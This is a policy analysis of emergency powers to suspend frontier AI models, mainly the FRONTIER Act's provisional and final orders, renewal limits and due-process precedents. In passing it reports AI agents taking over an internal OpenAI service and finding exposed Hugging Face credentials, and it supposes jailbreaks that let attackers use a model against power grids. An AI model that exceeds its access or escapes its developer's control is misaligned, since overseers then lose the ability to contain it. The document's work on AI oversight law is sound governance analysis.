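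The developer will usually be the first to know about a problem, and it can choose a precise remedy, such as blocking one account or restoring last week's version. OpenAI shut down its research model in July without being ordered to, but only after its staff had misjudged earlier warnings. People who see many harmless alerts tend to expect another one, so such mistakes can happen without a commercial motive. ARI and its allies concluded more broadly in their letter that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

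The developer normally has to carry out the decision, whoever makes it. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require companies to keep the technical means to obey an order. Requiring regular drills would also be sensible, because an untested switch may not work during an attack.

A British amendment would apply the emergency power to data centres. This could work even if a developer refused an order or had lost control of its model. But shutting down a data centre could also interrupt a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and it would achieve little if copies of the model were running elsewhere. A power over data centres makes most sense as a last resort, after an order to the developer has failed or when there is clearly no time for one.

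### One body to start an order and another to continue it

No institution combines the speed of a minister with the independence of a court, but a law can use both, as US surveillance law already does. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise electronic surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a court approves it. The attorney general must tell a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop.

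Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that finds a dangerous AI system can restrict it provisionally if the company doesn't correct the problem in time. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the restriction as justified. If somebody does, the Commission decides whether it was. This default is convenient for regulators, but it can keep a company under restriction even if neither the Commission nor any other member state has reviewed the case. It would be fairer to require a positive decision to continue an emergency order against a frontier model.

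Requiring a second body to confirm a suspension can greatly reduce the cost of mistakes. Suppose again that a suspension costs $50 million a day. If one official wrongly suspends a model for 45 days, the mistake costs $2.25 billion. Now suppose that the order lapses after three days unless a second body confirms it, and that this body confirms one false alarm in ten. The average cost of a mistake falls to $360 million, made up of $150 million for the first three days and $210 million for the one-in-ten chance that the suspension continues for the other 42.

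The second body will also sometimes reject real emergencies. If it recognises only 80 percent of them, the public loses its protection on the fourth day in the other 20 percent. That is still better than giving the second body a veto at the start, since three days may be long enough to fix a jailbreak or warn likely victims.

An official who knows that someone else will check an order may become less careful about issuing it. With these invented figures, the arrangement would stop saving money if wrongful orders became more than about six times as common. Requiring written reasons would discourage carelessness, as would publishing how often the second body had refused to confirm an official's orders.

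In the United States, the best pairing is probably a technical agency that can issue an emergency order and a federal court that can extend it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, judges are the only federal decision-makers in this comparison whom a president clearly can't dismiss. A cabinet secretary should also be able to issue an order, in case the agency hesitates as the FAA did. That would produce more false alarms, but each would be short. The first appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act would not replace court confirmation, because it goes to the secretary who issued the order, and the order stays in force unless the company wins.

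A court would still need technical help, which it could get by appointing its own experts. It should also hear from the developer, unlike the surveillance court, which normally hears only the government and has approved the great majority of applications. A judge with a few days to decide would still have incomplete evidence, but would only have to decide whether it justified keeping the model off for longer, not establish everything that had happened.

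Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the court misses its deadline. If the order lapses, the government has a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly, but a dangerous model could come back online because the court was busy. Keeping the order in force would avoid that risk but would let an official prolong a suspension by filing a case too complicated to decide in time.

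## How an emergency order would run under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order ends if the commerce secretary has not finished the case after 45 days, and the developer can then switch its model back on. But the bill bars courts from hearing almost all disputes until the secretary has issued a final order.

Section 8 of the bill, H.R. 9925, sets out the most detailed emergency procedure yet drafted for AI systems. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. Another sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on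 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update may change some details of the July procedure, which works as follows.

### What the secretary has to write down

A final order needs a written finding that a developer's work on or use of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must give the facts and main reasons behind the finding.

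If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment based on them must accompany the finding. But the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not require the secretary to publish methods, so a secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods would close this gap.

The secretary must also consult the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a post the bill would create, but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement. The secretary doesn't have to consult anyone outside the department, such as the intelligence agencies or the regulators of hospitals and banks. This arrangement is fast and makes clear who is responsible. Its weakness is that the only adviser the secretary must consult is someone the secretary appointed.

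Besides naming the developer and the model, every order must state:

- the basis for the order;
- the restrictions and a timetable for complying with them;
- the conditions for lifting the order;
- any fix that would remove the danger, if there is one.

In June, an order with these contents would have let Anthropic start on the right repair immediately, without guessing what had prompted the order.

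The secretary could restrict all use of a model or only some uses, such as those by certain people or for certain purposes. A restriction could also depend on safeguards, for example by banning access only while a particular filter is missing. Unlike WHO's Director-General, the secretary wouldn't have to consider milder alternatives before acting, but would later have to lift any part of an order that the danger doesn't require.

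### Which models and people an order covers

An order can stop a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model, including those made by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. That coverage would have been useful in July, when OpenAI at first missed one version of its research model.

If a developer retrains a suspended model to make it safer, the rule on modified versions still applies, and the developer can't release the new version until the secretary agrees. A well-written order would avoid this by applying only to versions that lack the fix.

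Orders also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against one product could delay its successor. This wider reach makes sense if the dangerous ability is likely to carry over. If it isn't, the developer has to persuade the secretary to make an exception.

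The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them. A cloud company that knowingly kept running the model for the developer could break the law. A rival that had independently trained a model on the suspended model's answers probably wouldn't, so the secretary would need a separate order against it.

### A provisional order, day by day

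A provisional order needs neither the full finding nor a technical assessment. The secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and state its case. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so an hour might be enough. If the danger is too immediate even for that, the secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

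Suppose a published jailbreak lets strangers use a model to attack power grids, and the secretary suspends the model without warning. The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day and loses at the hearing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | The secretary must have sent the order to four congressional committees |
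| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| 40 | The secretary must have held the hearing and ruled |
| 44 | The secretary issues a final order, and the developer sues the same day |
| 54 | The court must have set a schedule for the case |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the secretary has renewed it |

The secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

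A final order can only replace a provisional order that is still in force, so in this example the secretary has five days after the ruling to issue the final order. If the secretary never ruled on the hearing request, the secretary couldn't issue a final order and the suspension would end on day 45. The secretary could then impose another provisional order only if the facts had materially changed.

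The developer can bring the end forward by asking for a hearing early. If the secretary rules on day d and issues no final order, the provisional order lapses on whichever of these days comes first:

day 45 or day d + 7.

A developer that asks for a hearing on day 1 must get a ruling by day 31, so the provisional order ends by day 38. Asking this early gives the developer less time to prepare. If it doesn't ask for a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days for requesting one are over, or wait until nearly day 45.

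At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending suppliers, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well short of proof. The secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline and makes no exception for classified material. If the best evidence is classified, the secretary might have to choose between disclosing it and not using it. The secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the developer argues its case before the department that suspended its model.

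A developer that has fixed the problem may do better to apply for the order to be lifted, because the secretary must answer within 14 days, less than half the time allowed for a hearing. Even without an application, the secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the order's conditions or the danger has passed. The secretary judges whether either has happened, and can quickly reject repeat applications that contain nothing new.

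### No ordinary court until the final order

If Lutnick had issued the 18-day June order as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, it could have ended before any ordinary court could review it. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first night, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to rule, but he lifted the controls on 30 June. A court would also have had to dismiss a customer's lawsuit like Legion LegalTech's.

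Courts could reasonably be kept out at first, because on day 2 a judge would have little evidence, and pausing the order by mistake would put a dangerous model back online. But the bill lets the secretary control when judges can step in. A secretary who came to doubt the evidence could let the order lapse on day 45 and never have to defend it in an ordinary lawsuit. Losing its main product for that long could put a small developer out of business.

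The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. That exception may not clearly cover a developer that accepts the law but says the secretary used it to punish criticism. Anthropic won that kind of argument against the Pentagon in August. Courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but a clearer exception would be better than relying on that reluctance.

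After a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, and the court can then review the provisional order as well. The final order stays in force during the case unless the judge pauses it. The judge can overturn it only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge asks whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

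The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but can keep a provisional order unpublished if it lapses. Some secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, because a detailed order could show attackers what to try. That reason no longer applies once the developer has fixed the problem, so the bill could require publication then.

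Congressional committees must receive each order within three days, and word of how it ended within seven. The secretary must also report twice a year on how the department has used the power. Committee members could publicly question the secretary about a weak case for an order, but they couldn't lift it.

A developer that thinks an order is wrong can't safely ignore it. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The attorney general can also get a court to enforce the order without showing that the breach would cause irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs somebody else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The risk of prison for an executive probably deters the largest companies more than the daily penalty does.

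### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't use another law for this purpose unless that law expressly referred to section 8. If they tried, their order would be unenforceable and the developer could ask a court to block it.

Without this clause, a secretary who found the written findings and deadlines inconvenient could bypass them by sending another export-control letter. Parshall (2026), in *Congress moves at tech pace*, guesses that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch.

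The clause might not have stopped the June order, though. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that the order was really based, in substantial part, on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to avoid section 8 would therefore have a reason to describe the danger as less than catastrophic, even though a warning should make the severity of a danger clear.

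The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might also cover an informal request like the one OpenAI accepted in June. But such a request was never enforceable, and a company that feared worse treatment if it refused would probably still comply.

The greater risk is that nobody else could act if the commerce secretary hesitated. The president could order the secretary to act, or replace the secretary, but an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face might not leave enough time.

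Parshall, who founded the Canary Institute for AI Policy, also says that responding to a rogue model could involve the cyber defence agency CISA, the FBI and perhaps the Pentagon. The bill doesn't explain how they should work with Commerce, and he worries that lawyers would settle it "by conference call while the attack is ongoing". But the clause protects only the developer's own work on a model and use of it, so CISA could still help victims defend their networks and the FBI could pursue someone who had stolen the weights.

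The FBI's authority to seize the developer's servers would be less clear. Section 8 would probably not apply if agents took the servers as evidence of a crime, but it might if they took them to stop the model. Congress could settle this in advance by listing what other agencies may do while they wait for the secretary.

The exclusivity clause doesn't bind the states. The bill would separately override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 among the laws targeted. The subjects the bill lists don't include emergency shutdowns, so California might still be able to create the power that Newsom's recommendations describe.

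### How the secretary would find out

The bill requires only private verifiers to make referrals to the secretary. A verifier must do so within 72 hours of concluding that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary doesn't have to issue an order in response.

This duty covers only developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Parshall estimates that about five companies qualify. The secretary could still issue an order against any company that has trained a frontier model. The limit is partly defensible because continuous checking is expensive and the largest companies probably have most of the strongest models. But a smaller developer could train a dangerous model and have no verifier to report it.

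The referrals would also start late. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The secretary's own power has no such delay. A verifier that failed to refer a danger could lose its licence, but the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

For other developers, warnings would come mainly from their own reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. OpenAI's staff found on 4 July that agents had taken over an internal service. Under this rule, a report could have been due on 7 July, three days before an agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. But OpenAI might have disputed that the takeover was a loss of control, because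 the bill doesn't define the term.

The under secretary would have had to review that report but not to pass it on to the secretary. The developer decides much of what a report contains, since the bill itself requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Requiring the under secretary to pass on any report that suggests an imminent catastrophic risk would improve the process and add little work.

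Parshall's strongest criticism is that the bill grants no investigative powers, such as the power to demand documents. He contrasts this with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after an air crash. The Cyber Safety Review Board is a closer comparison. It began investigating major hacks in 2022, but it could not compel evidence and had no law to protect it. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was still investigating a break-in at telecoms companies.

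The criticism is somewhat overstated for the largest developers. The under secretary can order an extra assessment of them after an incident, and their verifiers have a right to see records, question staff and examine systems. The under secretary can then demand the verifier's full report and supporting material. But the under secretary would be investigating through a firm that the developer hired, and would have no comparable way to check a misleading report from a smaller developer.

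The under secretary's position is weak. The bill creates the post in one sentence, with no Senate confirmation or fixed term, and Parshall calls the result "an at-will appointee with no budget". Congress could provide money in a separate spending bill, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* even a fixed term might offer little protection against removal. But the under secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, and could charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, the department's existing testing body, so it is unclear whether its staff would help.

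Employees may notice a danger before a verifier or an official does. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect employees from being fired for reporting one. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the act. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protections, and Parshall thinks a four-line amendment could restore them.

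## Time limits and renewal

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary renew a final order every 90 days, so the Act's protection against an endless suspension depends on how seriously the secretary takes each renewal. US health secretaries have worked under a 90-day limit for more than twenty years. They have let most short emergencies lapse but renewed the longest ones with very little explanation.

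### The 90-day limit in public health

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency after consulting public health officials as necessary. The secretary must find that a disease or disorder presents an emergency, or that one exists for another reason, such as a bioterrorist attack. The section doesn't define "emergency". A declaration ends when the secretary says the emergency is over or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours, but Congress doesn't vote on the declaration.

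The secretary can renew a declaration any number of times, "on the basis of the same or additional facts". This makes the time limit much weaker, because the secretary can reuse the same reasons every quarter. The figures below come from the list of declarations kept by ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office.

| | Covid-19 | Opioid crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 31 January 2020 | 26 October 2017 |
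| Renewals | 13 | 35 by August 2026 |
| Total length | 3 years and 3 months | Nearly 9 years by August 2026 |
| Status | Expired on 11 May 2023 | In force in August 2026, with another renewal due in September |

The limit does work for temporary emergencies. Most declarations for storms and wildfires lapsed after one period. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the secretary declared emergencies in five states, renewed them in three that December, and renewed only Georgia's in 2025. Without the deadline, officials might well have left all five in place.

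The opioid record is much less encouraging. The renewal that Kennedy (2026) signed in March is one sentence long and cites only the "continued consequences of the opioid crisis". A year earlier, he had extended the emergency while deaths from fentanyl were falling, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* (2025). The department defends the renewals on the grounds that opioid overdoses still killed more than 56,000 people in 2024 and that the renewals preserve "key flexibilities", as ASPR puts it. The problem is still serious, but after nearly nine years it looks more like a chronic problem that needs permanent laws than an emergency.

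Ending a long emergency is also harder than ending a short one. *The End of the Covid-19 Public Health Emergency* (Leonard and Alexander, 2023) reported that by 2023 hundreds of health regulations depended on the Covid-19 declaration. The health secretary therefore gave state governors three months' notice that it would end (HHS, 2023). Even so, some measures continued after it ended. Doctors can still prescribe controlled drugs by video to patients they have never met in person, under a fourth temporary extension that runs to the end of 2026 (HealthLeaders, *HHS, DEA extend telemedicine flexibilities for prescribing controlled meds through 2026*, 2026).

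An AI order would probably be harder to extend than this record suggests. Few people want to end a declaration that releases money and relaxes rules, whereas the developer of an AI model would strongly oppose every renewal of an order against it. Some of the developer's rivals would support renewal, though.

### How Congress lost its veto

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to stop emergencies from continuing by default. A Senate committee had found four old emergencies still in force, including one that President Truman declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". Under the act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). Every six months, each chamber of Congress must also "meet to consider a vote" on ending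 it.

Congress has mostly ignored that duty. A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found no public record of another review until the 2005–06 Congress, when a member introduced a resolution to end an emergency. Congress now treats the six-month review as an opportunity to vote rather than an obligation.

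The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature (Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*). In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't change the law without presenting the legislation to the president, as the Constitution requires (Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*). Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 votes in the House instead of 218, and 67 in the Senate instead of 51.

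In 2019, majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress couldn't override the veto (The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*). Of the 16 such resolutions submitted by February 2025, only one became law. It ended the Covid-19 national emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

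The Preamble counted 48 national emergencies in force. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, and Trump continued it again in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The total is less alarming than it sounds, since in 2019 all but three of the 34 emergencies then in force involved the law that presidents use for economic sanctions (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Many of these sanctions have broad support, but presidents are using an emergency law for what amounts to permanent policy because Congress never wrote an ordinary law for it.

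### What the states changed after 2020

Several states responded to Covid-19 by taking away governors' power to renew emergencies. Pennsylvania's governor could previously declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it indefinitely. When the legislature tried to end the Covid-19 emergency in June 2020, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the governor could veto its resolution, much as in *Chadha*. Voters amended the state constitution in May 2021, so an emergency now lasts 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the governor can't declare a new one on substantially the same facts without the legislature's approval.

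In 2021, Kentucky's legislature set a 30-day limit on governors' emergency orders that restrict schools, businesses or gatherings. Governor Andy Beshear vetoed the law, the legislature overrode him, and the state's Supreme Court let it take effect that August. Beshear then had to call a special session. In three days, legislators extended the state of emergency to January 2022 but ended the statewide mask mandate in schools. They judged the measures separately instead of renewing them all in one sentence.

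Michigan already limited a governor's emergency declaration to 28 days unless the legislature extended it. When the legislature refused an extension on 30 April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer ended the emergency and declared a new one on the same facts within minutes. That October, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't get another 28 days this way. By four votes to three, it also struck down a 1945 law that gave governors emergency powers with no time limit. Within days, the state's health director reissued mask rules and limits on gatherings under a different public health law. A time limit on one power therefore achieves little if officials hold a similar power without one, which is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's clause barring officials from using other laws.

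There is little good evidence on whether the new limits made people safer or freer. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had weakened public health powers by September 2021, but a count of laws doesn't measure their effects. Comparing states' death rates would also reveal little about those effects, because many of the laws came after vaccines had changed the course of the pandemic, and the states that passed them differed from the rest in many other ways.

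The most useful comparison may be between the federal and Pennsylvania opioid emergencies, which had nothing to do with Covid-19. Pennsylvania's governor declared his in January 2018, three months after the federal one, and kept renewing it every 90 days. After the 2021 amendment, he needed the legislature's consent to renew it, didn't get it, and the emergency ended that August. The federal declaration, which a single official can renew, has lasted five years longer. This is only one case, and the governor was a Democrat while the legislature was Republican. A legislature led by his own party might have agreed to every extension.

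### Four ways to end an order

Laws use four devices to stop a temporary order from becoming permanent, and each deals with a different failure.

| Device | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Officials forget an order or put off ending it | Officials renew it out of habit, or it ends while the danger continues |
| Renewal by the same official on new findings | Officials rely on stale evidence | The official won't admit a mistake |
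| Renewal only by another body | An official prolongs an order to save face or gain leverage | The other body is deadlocked, absent or too compliant |
| Exit criteria written at the start | Officials keep changing their demands | The criteria turn out to measure the wrong thing |

Section 319 provides for automatic expiry but doesn't require new findings for renewal. The FRONTIER Act adds requirements for new findings and exit criteria, but nobody outside the Commerce Department has to agree to a renewal. That is a serious gap if an official acts in bad faith, because someone willing to invent a crisis could also invent a new finding every 90 days. Goitein (2025) warns in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that leaders who wish to rule by decree will be tempted to exploit or invent crises.

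A simple model shows why the choice of who renews can matter more than the number of days. Let L be the length of each period and r the chance that an order is renewed when a period ends. If r stays the same, the average total length is

L / (1 − r).

With a 90-day period and a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, an order lasts 900 days on average. Halving the period to 45 days reduces the average to 450 days. Keeping the 90-day period but giving renewals to a body that approves only half of them reduces it to 180 days. The chance of renewal may rise as the period gets shorter, because officials who have to renew an order every few weeks are likely to start doing so without much review.

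### Fitting the limits to an AI system

How well these devices suit an AI system depends on where the danger lies. If it lies in a weak safeguard, the developer may be able to fix it within days, and a 90-day period is far too long. Exit criteria help most in this case because the order can end as soon as the fix passes a test.

A criterion such as "the filter blocks the reported prompts" is easy to check, but a developer could meet it by blocking little beyond those prompts. "Independent testers find no way through in 100 hours" is harder to game, but the result depends on how good the testers are, and a determined tester may always find something. Officials could use the easier test to let vetted customers back in and the harder one to reopen the model to the public. They will sometimes need to revise the criteria as they learn more, and they should publish the reason when they do, or the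 developer will have trouble knowing what to aim for.

Expiry dates also protect a developer less when its products age quickly. If a model stays competitive for six months before something better replaces it, a 45-day provisional order followed by one 90-day final order could keep it offline for nearly three-quarters of that time. Commercially, that would be almost the same as a permanent order. By the first renewal, the developer may no longer care enough to contest it, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that the order was right.

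A danger in a model's weights is the hardest case because it will still be there when a 90-day order expires. Letting the order expire would release the model while it is as dangerous as when officials suspended it. A law that required *new facts* for each renewal could have the same effect, since there may be no new facts to find. It makes more sense to require a *new finding* that the danger remains, as the FRONTIER Act does, even if the facts behind it are old.

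Even a danger in the weights can shrink. Software companies may repair the flaws a model was good at exploiting, or several other models may reach the same ability, so that suspending one of them no longer protects anybody. Before renewing an order, an official should therefore check both whether the model is still dangerous and whether the order still reduces the danger, since checking only the first could keep a model offline for years to no purpose.

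### When an emergency should become ordinary regulation

US drug law has a useful procedure for dangers that persist. On 5 December 2026 HHS (2026) announced temporary orders placing 7-OH, an opioid found in the kratom plant, and three related substances in the strictest category of controlled drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can issue such an order to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The order lasts two years, or three if the process for permanent control is under way, and lapses if the government hasn't finished that process by then.

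Like a molecule, a set of weights doesn't become safer with time. Under the drug procedure, regulators therefore use the temporary period to write a permanent rule. Three years would be far too long for AI, because several generations of models could come and go. Six months, with a short extension while a rule is being finished, seems closer to right.

The deadline has to actually limit how long an order lasts, though. In 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent only in July 2025. Although the extensions required approval from Congress rather than the DEA, the temporary ban lasted for years because legislators didn't want to be responsible for letting fentanyl variants become legal. They would probably be similarly reluctant to let an order against a frightening AI model expire.

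An order should become a rule once officials expect the danger to last, or once they would want the same restriction on any model with the same abilities. A general rule is fairer than a series of renewals because it binds the suspended developer's competitors too. Other companies also get a chance to comment on a rule before it takes effect, which they don't get with an order against one company. The main objection is that US agencies often need more than a year to write a major rule, and by then the model that prompted it may be obsolete. Agencies with good cause can issue an interim rule before taking comments, but interim rules can also stay in place for years without being made final, as the one on video prescriptions has.

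The switch back to ordinary regulation needs its own timetable. In June 2026 the US health department moved to end the declarations that had let companies sell Covid-19 products on emergency terms since 2020. It gave device manufacturers 180 days and drug manufacturers a year to seek normal approval (Rhoades and Valcarcel (2026), in *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations*). A developer whose model had been running under emergency conditions, such as a restriction to approved customers, would need similar notice of the permanent requirements.

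Congress could allow only one renewal of an emergency order against an AI model. After that, the commerce secretary would have to propose a rule for all similar models or explain publicly why the danger was unique to this one. Some developers would no doubt oppose this, since an order that keeps a rival's model offline doesn't restrict theirs, but a general rule would.

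## Notice, hearing and appeal

A developer needs a hearing if the order was a mistake from the first day, because limits on renewal do little to help in that case. For more than a century, US courts have let officials act first in emergencies and hold the hearing afterwards.

### When officials may act first

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking property without "due process of law", which ordinarily requires notice and some kind of hearing beforehand. An early and influential ruling on the emergency exception came from a dispute over poultry.

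In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad. The company refused because the city's ordinance gave it no hearing. The city then stopped business at the whole warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods on average. The company argued that the poultry would keep for three months in storage, so there was plenty of time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). It reasoned that somebody would have to guard the poultry in the meantime, and that legislators could decide this wasn't safe enough. The owner could still sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

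The justices also remarked that stopping the entire business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company hadn't pressed the point. A developer could make the same objection to an order that took down all its products because of one model.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950) extended the exception to a product that nobody thought dangerous. In late 1948 officials seized shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, eleven times because they considered its sales booklet misleading. The justices acknowledged that such seizures could do irreparable damage to a business, but held that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned". Justice Robert Jackson dissented because the trial court had found that officials brought so many cases in order to harass the company, and the majority didn't address that finding. The decision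 offers little reassurance to a developer that suspects officials of holding a grudge against it. However, each Nutrilite seizure began a court case, so a judge was involved from the start, which would not be true of an order under either House bill.

The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case about disability benefits that the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. Officials had told George Eldridge why they planned to stop his payments and let him answer in writing, but he could get an oral hearing only after the payments stopped. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure. It told judges to weigh three factors:

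- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The justices thought an oral hearing would add little, since these decisions usually rested on doctors' written reports.

Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* dealt with orders much closer to an AI suspension. Federal inspectors could stop a coal mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. A lower court had called the standard too subjective because one company had got three such orders overturned on appeal. The lower court also wanted officials to answer requests for relief within 24 hours instead of five days. The justices disagreed on both points. They thought the overturned orders showed that the appeals worked, but left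 open what would happen if someone proved a "pattern of abuse".

The mining law gave inspectors a fairly concrete test, which was whether a rational person would accept exposure to the danger for as long as it took to fix. Its orders also lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. A law on AI orders that lacked both features would be harder to defend by citing *Hodel*.

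### The three factors applied to a model

Courts would probably let officials suspend a dangerous model before a hearing. It is less clear how much notice the developer should get and how soon the hearing must follow.

The developer's private interest is large because it may never recover the customers it loses, whereas Eldridge could have received back payments if he had won. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of legal challenges to AI restrictions, expect this interest to rest on a model's commercial value. They doubt that courts would recognise an interest before a model exists, though money already spent on development might create one. They advise legislators to state when a developer's entitlement begins. Officials could then stop a planned training run with less procedure than for a product on sale.

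Extra safeguards would help most by reducing the risk of a mistake. Unlike a routine medical report, evidence about a model is often new and disputed, and the developer can quickly try the reported prompts itself. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government examined Amazon's findings together only after the models were offline. A few hours of joint review beforehand might have changed or at least narrowed the order.

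The government's interest is very strong when the feared harm is a catastrophe. But warning a developer is usually safer than warning a seller of bad food, who could move the stock overnight. The developer could delete its logs, so the notice should instruct it to preserve them. Officials should skip the notice if a model is already attacking somebody, or if it might read about the coming shutdown in the company's messages.

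Some invented numbers show when notice is worth the delay. Suppose that half of all planned orders are false alarms, that six hours' notice lets developers expose a quarter of those, and that a wrongful three-day suspension costs $150 million. Notice then saves an average of

0.5 × 0.25 × $150 million = $18.75 million

per planned order. If the wait risks a $1 billion loss, notice pays as long as the chance of that loss during the six hours is below about 1.9 percent. For a trillion-dollar disaster, the chance has to be below 0.002 percent. Notice therefore makes sense for a typical jailbreak, but not when there are signs of an imminent attack on a power grid.

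### Five orders against single products

Regulators have used emergency powers against pesticides, driverless cars and chatbots, with very different evidence and speed.

| Product | Evidence | Speed | Challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinoseb, US, 1986 | Early studies suggesting birth defects and sterility | Months after doubts arose | Growers sued | Growers partly won; permanent ban in 1988 |
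| DCPA, US, 2024 | A study of thyroid effects in fetuses | Two years after the study arrived | The maker gave up | Permanent ban within three months |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | A crash and a dispute over video of it | 22 days after the crash | None in court | Driverless taxi service never returned |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy failings and a data leak | 10 days after the leak | OpenAI negotiated | Service back after four weeks |
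| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Inadequate answers about users' data | Two days after the first questions | The company denied that EU law applied | App gone from Italian app stores |

On 7 October 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped the sale and use of about 300 products containing dinoseb, a weedkiller that American farmers had used for nearly forty years. The agency's head, Lee Thomas, described "a very serious risk of birth defects" for the children of pregnant workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dinoseb Banned as Herbicide; Danger to Workers Cited*. Four manufacturers asked for a hearing, which opened on 20 October, but they withdrew ten days later.

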